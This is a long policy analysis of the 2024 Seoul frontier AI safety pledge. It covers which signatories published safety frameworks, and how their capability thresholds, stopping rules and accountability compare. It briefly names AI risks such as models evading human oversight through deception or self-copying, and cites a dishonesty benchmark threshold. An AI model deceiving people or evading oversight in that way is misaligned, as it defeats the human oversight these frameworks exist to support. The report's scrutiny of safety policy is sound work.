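# Did the Seoul AI Summit Pledge Produce Working Safety Frameworks or Paper Compliance?

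## What the companies promised in Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments for short, are a voluntary pledge about severe risks from advanced AI. Sixteen companies made it on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, which the United Kingdom and South Korea co-hosted. The UK government's press release that day, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, lists them. Nine are American (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI), two are South Korean (Samsung Electronics and Naver) and two are from the United Arab Emirates (the Technology Innovation Institute and G42). The other three are Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France and Zhipu.ai of China. Four more signatories joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the research organisation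 METR.

Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit in the series, which France hosted in February 2025. A safety framework is a policy on how a company will assess severe risks from its models and what it will do if they appear. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had such policies when the pledge came out. In this report, "early frameworks" means those three companies' policies, and "later frameworks" means those that signatories first published after 21 May 2024.

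### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is based on a conditional promise. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer whose author helped develop the idea, gives the general form: if a model can do X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place and will delay the model if those safeguards are not ready.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards. In the primer's example, a model reaches the threshold if it could coach a malicious novice through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon, well enough to give that person a substantial chance of success. Two safeguards then apply. The developer may deploy the model only in a form from which a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights,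 the numbers that make up a trained model. Theft matters because anyone who holds the weights can undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. Under the stopping rule, a developer that cannot put both safeguards in place should not deploy the model, or even keep it, until it can.

It is hard to tell when a model has reached the threshold. Nobody can responsibly run the most direct experiment, in which volunteers would try to build a weapon with a model's help. Researchers can approximate it in a laboratory with a harmless substitute, but such trials are slow and expensive, so most testing in 2024 relied on quicker methods, such as questions about biology and chemistry. These tests are deliberately easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is probably some way from the threshold, but one that passes may not have crossed it. Poor prompting or missing tools can also lower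 a model's score, and memorised answers can raise it. Some companies therefore leave a safety margin and act when tests suggest that a model is near the threshold.

Once safeguards are in place, frameworks commonly require a second assessment to analyze the remaining risk, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI risks. This assessment often draws on red-teaming, in which a team attacks the safeguards to test whether they hold.

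A company could instead set its threshold as an amount of risk, such as a given rise in the likelihood of a major attack. That is closer to what people care about, but such likelihoods are very hard to estimate. Companies have mostly used capability thresholds "as a proxy for risk", in the words of the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, a consensus document from an industry body. The Seoul text permits either approach.

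The commitments described so far cover risk assessment and risk mitigation. *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025) adds governance as a third core area, meaning the arrangements for running the process inside a company and for overseeing it.

### The eight paragraphs

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text, which has eight numbered paragraphs under three outcomes. Five paragraphs cover managing risk, one covers accountability and two cover transparency. They apply only to "frontier AI", meaning highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A signatory with less advanced models could argue that it has little to assess.

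Under paragraph I, companies promised to assess risks across a model's life, always before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They should consider how well their safeguards work and, again "as appropriate", the results of outside evaluations.

Under Paragraph II, companies will set thresholds at which severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, "would be deemed intolerable". They will also assess whether a model has breached a threshold and monitor how close it is to doing so. Each company chooses its own thresholds, and should do so with input from trusted actors, including its home government "as appropriate". It should also explain how it decided and give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose intolerable risk. The explanation and examples are a weaker commitment than the thresholds because they come under "should" rather than "will".

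The definition of "thresholds" contains what may be the most demanding line in the document: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." The wording doesn't specify who should be able to make this assessment, and a company could argue that its own staff are enough. But the signatories also undertook to "demonstrate" through their published frameworks how they had met the commitments, and a demonstration that only the company can understand would show little. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, expected the pledge to "help the public to judge whether individual companies are doing enough for safety". The public can do that only if people outside the companies can also assess whether thresholds have been breached.

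The companies' text does not define "severe risks" either. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that ministers named two examples the next day: a model that meaningfully helps someone to acquire or use chemical or biological weapons, and a model that evades human oversight, for instance through deception or by copying itself. They also agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, with proposals due for discussion in France. Without shared ones, two companies can both honour paragraph II and set very different thresholds.

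In Paragraph III, the companies promised to describe how they identify and apply safeguards, from changes to a model's behaviour to security for unreleased weights.

Paragraph IV contains the stopping rule. Companies commit to set out explicit processes for models that meet or exceed a threshold, including a process to develop and deploy them further only if "they assess" that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards cannot keep the risk below it. Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, said the companies would set "thresholds of risk beyond which they won't release their models". Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the promise to halt and said other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany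 it.

The commitment to halt development or deployment isn't qualified by "as appropriate", but each company sets its own risk threshold and judges whether its safeguards keep a model below it. A company that rates its safeguards highly might therefore never conclude that it has to halt. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, read the commitment even more loosely. It called the halt a "key requirement", but described it as "taking appropriate action such as restricting further development and public deployment" until effective safeguards exist, which would let a company keep deploying a model with restrictions.

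Under paragraph V, companies keep investing in their ability to do all of the above and take account of emerging best practice and standards.

The text addresses accountability only in paragraph VI, which commits companies to adhere to paragraphs I to V, including by "assigning roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources". This is a real obligation, and many corporate policies don't go as far as promising "sufficient resources". But companies need not publish who holds the roles or separate the staff who approve a release from the staff who check it. The Forum's version is weaker here too, because frameworks "may list" the measures that ensure internal compliance, "to the extent feasible".

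The last two paragraphs concern outsiders. In paragraph VII, companies promise public transparency about how they implement the earlier commitments, except where publication would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". An exception is reasonable because a detailed account of how a model performed on a weapons test could itself be dangerous, but each company decides for itself when the exception applies. Companies should still share the withheld information with trusted actors, such as their home governments, "as appropriate".

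In paragraph VIII, companies promise to explain "how, if at all" governments, academics, civil society and the public help assess the companies' risks, the adequacy of their frameworks and their adherence to them. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a commentary posted soon after the announcement, pointed out that this is a promise to explain whether outsiders are involved, not to involve them. A company could comply by writing that no outsider is involved. The commentary also expressed regret that the commitments don't cover internal deployment, meaning a company's in-house use of its own models, for instance to develop further AI.

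In the preamble, the signatories also reserved the right to change their approaches as the science develops, and promised to be open about any changes, "including their reasons, through public updates". The Forum's brief only advises firms to "consider noting" when they will make material revisions public.

### Nobody to enforce it

The pledge created no body to check compliance and no penalty for failure. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) applies a standard from the political scientist Mark Bovens, who holds that accountability needs information, a forum in which the powerful must justify themselves, and someone able to impose consequences. The paper concludes that voluntary commitments by AI companies, including those made in Seoul, meet none of these conditions. The companies choose what to disclose, and no forum or sanction exists. The UK's AI Security Institute, the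 government body that tests advanced models, cannot compel disclosure, require changes to a model or block its release.

The British government's account is consistent with that. In July 2025 Feryal Clark, a junior minister, answered a parliamentary question about what ministers were doing to ensure that signatories honoured the pledge. She said the government expected them "to stand by their agreements" and that the Institute was in discussions with all major developers (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). She named no step that the government would take against a company that broke the pledge. The summits have no permanent staff who could follow up, because each host government supplies its own secretariat. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a standing one. The Seoul text also does not require independent audits, which are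 a central part of the voluntary pledge that six developers made at the White House in September 2026 (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

Some people defended the pledge's loose wording in 2024. Gillian Hadfield, of the University of Toronto, praised the pledge for leaving room to adapt as the technology changed, and Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, thought it would help lay the foundation for domestic regulation. On that view, what companies did with the freedom matters more than the wording.

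### Five tests

The pledge has no enforcer, so it can constrain a company only if outsiders can see what the company committed to do and whether it did it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that vague commitments make it hard to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it has kept its word. Five tests follow from the Seoul text, though two are stricter than its wording.

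1. Can an outsider tell whether a model crossed a threshold? This comes from paragraph II, on the reading that "possible to assess" includes people outside the company. A threshold passes if informed readers with the same test results would reach the same answer. A phrase like "significant help to an attacker", with no test and no cut-off, does not.

2. Does crossing the threshold require an action? Paragraphs III and IV are the basis. A framework passes if it ties the threshold to a set safeguard or a halt. It fails if the tie consists of discretionary language, wording such as "may" or "as appropriate" that leaves the company free to do nothing.

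3. Does the framework name the people who decide and the people who check? An office or committee is enough. Paragraph VI requires companies only to assign roles, so this test is stricter than the text. The reason for the extra step is practical: outsiders cannot hold an unnamed official to anything.

4. Did the company act as written when it released models? Adherence is the first duty in paragraph VI. Much of the evidence comes from model cards, the documents that companies publish with a model to report its tests and limits.

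5. Did the company explain its changes? The preamble requires reasons and leaves the direction of change open. A company that weakens a promise and openly gives its grounds passes, although the weakened promise may then fail the second test.

A framework is substantive to the extent that it obliges identifiable people to act under conditions outsiders can observe, and they do act. It is paper compliance to the extent that the company has published a document without limiting what it can do. Organisation theorists call this symbolic compliance, meaning adopting a policy for appearance without changing practice.

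Most frameworks could fall between working safety measures and paper compliance. A company might set a precise numerical threshold but not say who decides what happens when a model exceeds it. Another might publish a vague framework but test its models very carefully. The public would then be relying on the company's goodwill, and the framework would add little.

The fourth test also depends on the first. If outsiders cannot tell whether a model crossed a threshold, they cannot tell whether the company ignored one, so a clean record under a vague framework is weak evidence of good conduct. Because breaches of a precise framework are easier to detect, counting known breaches would tend to make the companies that promised least look better than they should.

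## Who published a framework, and when

Twelve of the twenty signatories have published a safety framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a public list of the documents. Of the other eight, IBM and Samsung have published related documents. IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung wrote a framework for AI that runs on devices, but METR counts neither as a framework for severe risks. The remaining six are 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai.

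METR's list is current to December 2025, and checks from mid-2026 agree with it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that eight of the twenty signatories had not honoured the pledge, including all three Chinese companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026, also lists Mistral and Z.ai as signatories with no published framework.

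The deadline was 10 February 2025, when the Paris summit opened.

| Signatory | First framework | Met the deadline? | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Yes | Version 3.0, by June 2026 |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Yes | Second document added, May 2026 |
| Google (DeepMind) | 17 May 2024 | Yes | Version 3.1, April 2026 |
| Naver | 17 June 2024 | Yes | Version 2.0, July 2026 |
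| Meta | 3 February 2025 | Yes | Version 2, by June 2026 |
| G42 | 6 February 2025 | Yes | Published, December 2025 |
| Microsoft | By March 2025 | Yes, or weeks late | Revised, February 2026 |
| Amazon | Early 2025, by March | Yes, or weeks late | Published, December 2025 |
| Cohere | By March 2025 | Yes, or weeks late | Published, December 2025 |
| Magic | By March 2025 | Yes, or weeks late | Published, December 2025 |
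| NVIDIA | By March 2025 | Yes, or weeks late | Published, December 2025 |
| xAI | By March 2025, as a draft | Draft at most | Revised, June 2026 |
| IBM | None for severe risks | No | General governance document |
| Samsung | None for severe risks | No | Framework for on-device AI |
| 01.AI | None | No | None, mid-2026 |
| Inflection AI | None | No | None, mid-2026 |
| MiniMax | None | No | None, mid-2026 |
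| Mistral AI | None | No | None, mid-2026 |
| Technology Innovation Institute | None | No | None, mid-2026 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None | No | None, mid-2026 |

Several of the exact dates come from *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of how companies change their frameworks. The date "by March 2025" is based on METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, whose March 2025 edition counted twelve frameworks. Any company given that date was therefore at most seven weeks late if it missed the deadline.

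Mistral is probably the most important of the companies that haven't published a framework. In October 2026 it released the weights of Mistral Large 4, which it ranks among the world's most capable open models. It reported that the model refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests on average. That result is useful, but it doesn't show how dangerous a model would have to be before Mistral withheld it, and people who download the weights can train the refusals away. Mistral could argue that its models aren't advanced enough for the pledge to cover them. It could also point out that it has signed the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign the Code supply a framework to the EU's AI Office, so Mistral may well have one that the public can't see, but the Seoul pledge was to publish it.

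### The Midas Project's tracker

Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, announced the results of a tracker covering the original sixteen signatories. The tracker recorded whether each company had publicly fulfilled every component of the pledge. It also included letter grades for the quality of the commitments as written and, where there was evidence, as carried out.

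Ten of the sixteen companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not fulfilled every component. Six companies got an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-.

METR counts only six of the original sixteen companies as having no framework for severe risks, so at least four of the ten that failed must have fallen short in some other way, such as publishing late or leaving something out. Meta, for example, failed even though it published a week before the deadline.

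The other six companies passed on every component, but none scored above a B-. A company could apparently do everything the pledge asked and still have a mediocre policy. The Midas Project also found that risk thresholds were vague at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft, so fewer companies, and perhaps none, would have passed if the tracker had strictly applied the pledge's line about being able to assess breaches. The grades are one group's judgement, and the group seems to have been generous on this point.

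### Why the counts differ

Published tallies of who kept the promise vary a good deal, mostly because people count different things.

The Midas Project graded sixteen signatories, while METR and Zhang and colleagues count twenty. The UK government's page for the pledge shows that officials added organisations to the list on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline. The four additions to the original sixteen are Magic, NVIDIA, 01.AI and MiniMax. Two of the four have a framework, so including them lowers the share of signatories that published one from ten in sixteen to twelve in twenty.

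Drafts are another difference. xAI's first version was a draft, and someone counting only final texts in February 2025 would have left it out.

The largest difference is over what qualifies as a framework. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites an IBM document subtitled "IBM's AI Safety and Governance Framework", and Samsung's document has "Safety Framework" in its name. Inflection has a page called "Our policy on frontier safety", cited in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). Accepting all three documents would bring the count to thirteen of the original sixteen companies, compared with ten by METR's standard and six by The Midas Project's.

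Even METR's standard is fairly permissive. METR counts Cohere's and NVIDIA's frameworks, which focus on the risks of particular uses, and it finds capability thresholds in only nine of the twelve documents.

### What the pledge caused

Three of the twelve frameworks predate the pledge, so it can account for at most nine. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), an account of British AI policy, describes the pledge as drawing inspiration from those three. Stelling and colleagues introduce all twelve as published "following the 2024 AI Seoul Summit", which could lead readers to overestimate what the summit achieved.

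The three early frameworks also had some outside prompting. In July 2023 seven American companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, promised the White House that they would test their models before release and protect unreleased weights. METR introduced the idea of a safety framework the same year, and Anthropic published the first one that September.

On 27 October 2023, just before hosting the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the British government published 42 recommended practices in nine categories. One category, "responsible capability scaling", covered roughly what companies now put in a safety framework. Six companies released their safety policies the same day, at the government's request.

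Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues carried out what they called a rapid review of the replies. Fifteen researchers gave each company two points for a practice it clearly met, one for a practice it might have met and none for a failure, and at least two people checked every score. Anthropic scored highest, with 82% of the available points, followed by Google DeepMind and Microsoft with 75% each, OpenAI with 74%, Amazon with 58% and Meta with 48%. The scores cover much more than scaling policies, including data audits and the physical security of data centres.

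Only Anthropic had already published a scaling policy when the companies responded to the British request. OpenAI was working on a "Risk-Informed Development Policy", and Google DeepMind wrote that it was "currently preparing" its approach to future models. Microsoft simply referred to OpenAI's unfinished policy. So the request didn't start the work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, but it made both companies admit publicly that they had no finished policy. OpenAI published its framework less than two months later.

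Google DeepMind did not publish its framework until 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul announcement, in which Google promised to publish one. The timing seems unlikely to be a coincidence, so the summit may have sped up this early framework as well, even though the company had been preparing it for months.

The timing of the nine later frameworks is the best evidence that the pledge had an effect. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) states that companies announced over half of the twelve frameworks in 2025, which means at least seven. METR had counted all twelve by March, so those seven or more came out within about three months. At most two of the nine, including Naver's, appeared in the seven months between the Seoul summit and the end of 2024. Meta and G42 published in the last week before the deadline. Google DeepMind, which had already met its obligation,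 issued a new version of its framework on 4 February.

No other event explains that bunching well. Companies could see European rules coming, which gave them a reason to write a framework, but the EU didn't finish its Code of Practice until July 2025. California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish and follow a framework, became law that September.

The record of Meta and Amazon supports the same conclusion. They scored lowest in the Bletchley review, which mentions scaling policies in preparation at OpenAI and Google DeepMind but not at either of them. Both published frameworks around the Seoul deadline. Microsoft is a less convincing case, because it was already relying on OpenAI's policy in 2023 and might have written its own anyway. Magic and NVIDIA are even harder to judge, because they joined after the summit and may already have planned to publish frameworks when they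 signed.

The timing is good evidence that the pledge affected when companies published, but weaker evidence that they would never have published without it. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, so the largest American developers would have needed a framework by then anyway. For those companies, the pledge may have brought publication forward by about a year. That was still useful, because it gave outsiders more time to read and criticise the documents.

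Among Chinese developers, signing the pledge made no visible difference to whether a company published a framework. The three Chinese companies that signed haven't published one, and the Future of Life Institute found that Alibaba and DeepSeek, which didn't sign, haven't either. Nine of the eleven American signatories have a framework, and so do Cohere in Canada, Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. Where a company is based, and the scrutiny it gets there, may matter more than whether it signed.

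In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed a separate set of commitments under a state-backed industry alliance, according to Zhang and colleagues. They pledged to assess models for safety before release and to keep testing them afterwards. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a framework for developers to adopt, with "red lines" for unacceptable risks. Chinese regulators already require security assessments before public-facing models are released, though Zhang and colleagues note that these rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems rather than catastrophes.

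### After the deadline

The number of published frameworks stopped rising at twelve. METR counted twelve in March 2025 and again in December, and the 2026 figure of eight non-compliant signatories implies the same number. If the remaining companies had only been slow, one or two would probably have published by then. Companies seem to have published because a summit was approaching and ministers and journalists were watching. Once the summit had passed, the pledge seems to have put little pressure on those that hadn't published.

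Neither of the next two summits has produced an official list of which signatories complied. The UK government last updated its page for the pledge three days before the deadline, to add signatories. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, cites The Midas Project's tracker for what happened after the deadline.

The New Delhi summit in February 2026 produced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) lists separately from the Seoul pledge. The new commitments don't settle what should happen to companies that ignored the Seoul pledge.

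## Thresholds and stopping rules compared clause by clause

For the December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR checked the twelve published frameworks for nine elements and quoted the passages it relied on. Three elements concern risk assessment: capability thresholds, a timetable for tests, and testing that draws out a model's full capabilities. Four concern mitigation: security for model weights, safeguards on deployed models, conditions for halting deployment, and conditions for halting development. The other two, accountability and a plan for updating the framework, concern governance. Buhl and colleagues use the same three areas in their survey for the UK AI Security Institute.

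For the early companies, METR used revised versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). The later texts include Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025). METR reports how many frameworks contain each element, but the totals here are by company.

| Company | Text compared | Elements (of 9) | Missing |
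|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Version 2.2, May 2025 | 9 | None |
| OpenAI | Version 2, April 2025 | 9 | None |
| Google DeepMind | Version 3.0, September 2025 | 9 | None |
| Meta | February 2025 | 9 | None |
| G42 | February 2025 | 9 | None |
| Microsoft | Version 1, February 2025 | 9 | None |
| Amazon | Early 2025 | 8 | Halting development |
| Magic | By March 2025 | 7 | Halting deployment; full-capability testing |
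| xAI | Version current in December 2025 | 6 | Halting development; full-capability testing; test timetable |
| Naver | June 2024 | 5 | Thresholds; weight security; halting development; full-capability testing |
| NVIDIA | By March 2025 | 5 | Thresholds; halting deployment; full-capability testing; test timetable |
| Cohere | Early 2025 | 4 | Thresholds; halting deployment; halting development; full-capability testing; test timetable |

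The three early companies' full marks mean less than they seem to, because METR first drew up the nine elements in August 2024 from what those companies' frameworks had in common. It later checked whether the newcomers' frameworks had the same elements. A framework would get no credit for a good idea that the early three lacked.

The differences among the later frameworks are more informative. Three of the nine contain all the same elements as the early ones. Six set capability thresholds, and five set conditions for halting development. The other four, from Amazon, xAI, Naver and Cohere, set no conditions for halting development, although the Seoul stopping rule covers development as well as deployment.

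Cohere left out the most. Its framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code, but not biological weapons or models that act autonomously. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (March 2025 edition) attributes this to Cohere's focus on risks to its enterprise users. That focus explains why the framework covers discrimination and insecure code, which would worry a business customer. It is a weaker reason for omitting biological weapons, because most people at risk from a biological attack are not Cohere's customers.

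### Present but weak

METR's marks record whether a framework has a passage on a subject, so very different promises can earn the same mark. METR warns that listing a document in its index does not mean endorsing its substance. NVIDIA gets credit for a condition on halting development because it mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", but it does not say what would trigger a pause. Magic gets no credit for halting deployment, although it promises to have protective measures in place before it publicly deploys a model that exceeds the current frontier in coding. If the marks were based on what each company committed to do, NVIDIA might lose its credit and Magic might gain it.

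The same problem appears in testing, where both companies get the mark for different commitments. Anthropic commits to testing versions of a model without its safety training, on the assumption that attackers may steal the weights or get around its refusals. It also promises to give the model at least basic extra training in following instructions and using tools. Google DeepMind writes that "we seek to equip the model with appropriate scaffolding", meaning the tools and software around it.

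The count of elements can also miss a framework's strengths. Naver's framework has only five, but the company aims to evaluate its systems every three months, or sooner if performance has grown sixfold. Anthropic and Microsoft both use six-month intervals, with earlier checks in some circumstances.

Some marks depend on who reads the frameworks and when. In March 2025 METR found eight elements in Meta's framework, five in xAI's, and three each in Cohere's and NVIDIA's. By December all four totals had risen. xAI had replaced its draft, but the passages METR quotes from Meta and Cohere still describe their documents as first versions. Those two companies' higher totals therefore probably come from METR reading the documents differently, so a difference of one or two elements between companies shouldn't carry much weight.

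### Six thresholds for biological weapons

Biological weapons are the best subject for comparing thresholds, because most of the frameworks cover them and the companies describe similar dangers. Some of the thresholds cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons together. The table gives the level at which each company's strong safeguards begin or, for Meta, the level at which development stops.

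| Company and level | Whom the model helps | What counts as crossing | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | People with basic scientific or technical training | "Significantly" assisting them to obtain, produce or deploy a weapon | Online resources of 2023 |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | "Meaningful" help that enables them to create a known threat | Tools available in 2021 |
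| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Help that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |
| Microsoft, High | People with a scientific education, or experts | "Meaningful uplift" with a known threat, or with a novel one for experts | Not stated in the threshold |
| Meta, Critical | Small groups of low or moderate skill, or stronger groups for worse weapons | "Uniquely" enabling a listed threat scenario | Other ways to carry out the scenario |
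| G42 | One person with introductory biology | Enabling that person to develop a weapon, or helping to design a far more damaging one | Not stated in the threshold |

Suppose that in a laboratory trial, novices using the model completed 40% of the steps in a harmless stand-in for weapons work, and novices with only a search engine completed 25%. None of the six thresholds contains a rule for deciding whether that gap is "significant", "meaningful" or enough to "enable" anyone. Two informed readers with the same results could disagree, so all six fail the first of the five tests if it is applied strictly, although by different margins.

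Anthropic describes the comparison in the most detail. It imagines attackers with funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise, and asks what they could achieve with full access to the model. It admits in a note that the comparison "is hard to make in practice". It also keeps a list of specific capabilities that would trigger stronger safeguards, which would probably settle many cases. It treats the list as sensitive and planned to share it only with bodies such as government AI safety institutes. Secrecy is reasonable for a list of steps toward a weapon, but it means the public can't see the version of the threshold that would be easiest to check.

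Anthropic's text is also slightly inconsistent. The summary describes help to create or obtain "and deploy" a weapon, while the appendix, which gives the full definition, has "obtaining, producing, or deploying". Only the appendix's wording would clearly cover a model that helped someone make a pathogen but not release it.

Anthropic's vague threshold is stricter than it looks because the company must make a positive case that a model is far enough below it. If it can't, it commits to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold", so doubt leads to more safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, still decide whether the case is good enough.

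OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model and compares the results with "indicative thresholds", scores it has chosen beforehand as signs that a model may have crossed a capability threshold. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then reviews the results using "holistic judgment". If the scores stay below the indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that the model is below the capability threshold and recommend no further action. OpenAI describes this system without giving the threshold scores, but it defines the harm it has in mind as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

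Google DeepMind's threshold is probably the hardest of the six for an outsider to apply. It refers to "reference scenarios" that the document doesn't describe and to "severe scale", for which it gives no figure. The company also sets "alert thresholds", which a model is meant to reach before the main threshold, but it doesn't publish the scores for them.

Meta's scenarios are more concrete. In one, small groups of low or moderate skill "can consistently execute relevant and complex wet-lab biological protocols". An outside laboratory could test something close to that. Microsoft ties its levels to education, such as a PhD or a science degree, so the test subjects are at least identifiable. G42 presumes its model is below the threshold if the model scores lower on relevant open benchmarks than another company's model that is "definitively below the capability threshold". Outsiders could partly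 reproduce this screening, but it can't show that a model has crossed the threshold.

### Meta's "uniquely enable" test

A Meta model reaches the Critical level only if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. The word "uniquely" makes the threshold depend on what the model adds to an attacker's other options. If a textbook, a contractor or another company's model would also enable the scenario, Meta's model doesn't qualify.

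Comparing a model with what is already available is sensible, because a model that repeats what is in any library doesn't make the world more dangerous, and without some comparison a threshold would catch search engines. Amazon and every company in the table except G42 and Microsoft write a comparison into the threshold itself. It matters whether the point of comparison is fixed. OpenAI compares with 2021 and Anthropic with 2023, so neither baseline includes later AI models. Anthropic explains that it wants to know how much risk the current generation of models is creating. Google DeepMind excludes generative AI from its comparison altogether. Meta's comparison moves as other tools improve, and so apparently does Amazon's, which requires "material uplift" beyond "other publicly available research or tools".

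If a company compares each new model with whatever is already available, it could release a series of models, each slightly more dangerous than what came before, and never cross its threshold. Comparing against a fixed year prevents this because the increases add up and eventually cross the threshold. All three early companies chose a fixed comparison, unlike Meta and Amazon, and the element count understates how important this difference is.

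The early frameworks aren't stronger on every subject. Anthropic set no threshold for cyberattacks in version 2.2, listing them as a capability to investigate because it considered the right threshold and safeguards unclear. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, G42 and Amazon all had one. Meta set no threshold for automating AI research, which it treats as something to consider when testing for other dangers.

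### Thresholds with numbers

Anthropic's highest threshold for automated AI research sets a number for growth in effective compute, a measure that combines the computing power used for training with improvements in how efficiently developers use it. Anthropic estimates that between 2018 and 2024 training compute grew 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms were worth another 2.8-fold, and improvements after training another threefold. Together these multiply to about 35-fold a year. A model crosses the threshold if it causes two years of such progress in one, which is 35 × 35, or roughly a thousandfold. An outsider couldn't easily apply this threshold, because one of the three factors is Anthropic's informal estimate and companies know far more about their own efficiency gains than anyone else does.

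xAI and Magic rely on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, more heavily than the other companies. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, xAI's condition for deploying a system is that it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry benchmark, which xAI built with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Given the results, anyone could tell whether a model passed.

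The score counts how often the model answers, which reflects its refusals but gives very little evidence of how dangerous its knowledge is. A model that gave expert help on 4% of the questions would pass, even though it would be more dangerous than one that failed by giving useless answers to 6%. Measuring refusals is a legitimate way to judge whether safeguards work, but it can't replace a capability threshold, particularly if someone steals the weights.

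xAI's limit for dishonesty is precise as well. It will deploy a model if the model is dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers when asked neutrally with its answers under pressure. A model that lied in 49% of cases would qualify. For cyberattacks xAI has no number, and relies on outside assessments that its models are below a human professional, together with its ordinary refusal policy.

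Magic, which builds coding models, uses the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench as an early trigger. If a model scores above 50%, Magic must have a full set of tests for dangerous capabilities, and it will halt further development if they aren't ready. This is one of the few triggers in the twelve frameworks that an outsider could verify with a single published score. The score has no direct connection to biology, and Magic may raise the threshold with its board's approval, but the trigger works as a signal that serious testing is due.

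### The case for qualitative thresholds

Microsoft defends leaving numbers out, writing that qualitative thresholds "offer important flexibility across different models and contexts" while the understanding of risk assessment is still developing. Its February revision, *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), keeps this position and describes processes that can incorporate better tests as they mature. Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis" for the same reason.

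In its record of earlier changes, Anthropic argues more specifically that tests chosen in advance may miss new dangers, or may be so easy that a harmless model sets them off. It also found it impractical to have the board approve its most accurate tests beforehand, because they change so often. This is fairly persuasive, since models can saturate a benchmark within months. If a framework had committed a company to a particular test in 2023, the test would probably have been a bad one.

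Other industries do have numerical risk thresholds. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of a workshop that the OECD and the UK AI Security Institute held at the Paris summit, gives the example of American aviation, where the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Some participants doubted that AI companies could set anything similar yet, because there are few past incidents to learn from, the systems keep changing, and a general-purpose model can cause harm in too many ways to list. Others replied that the nuclear industry was also new when it started discussing thresholds.

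The workshop also produced an argument against trusting numbers too much. Deciding how safe is safe enough is a value judgement, and a precise probability can conceal that. xAI's limits illustrate the problem, since readers can't tell from the figure "1 in 20" alone why that level is acceptable.

These arguments justify stating a threshold in words, but not keeping everything else private. OpenAI and Google DeepMind already have scores that prompt a closer look. They could publish at least the less sensitive ones, revise them whenever the tests improve, and explain each revision. Outsiders would then know when a model had reached the point of serious review, even if the final decision remained a judgement. According to the OECD account, thresholds are useful when someone can assess a model against them. A qualitative threshold can meet that condition if the company commits in advance to what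 evidence it will consider and who will judge it.

### What happens when safeguards fall short

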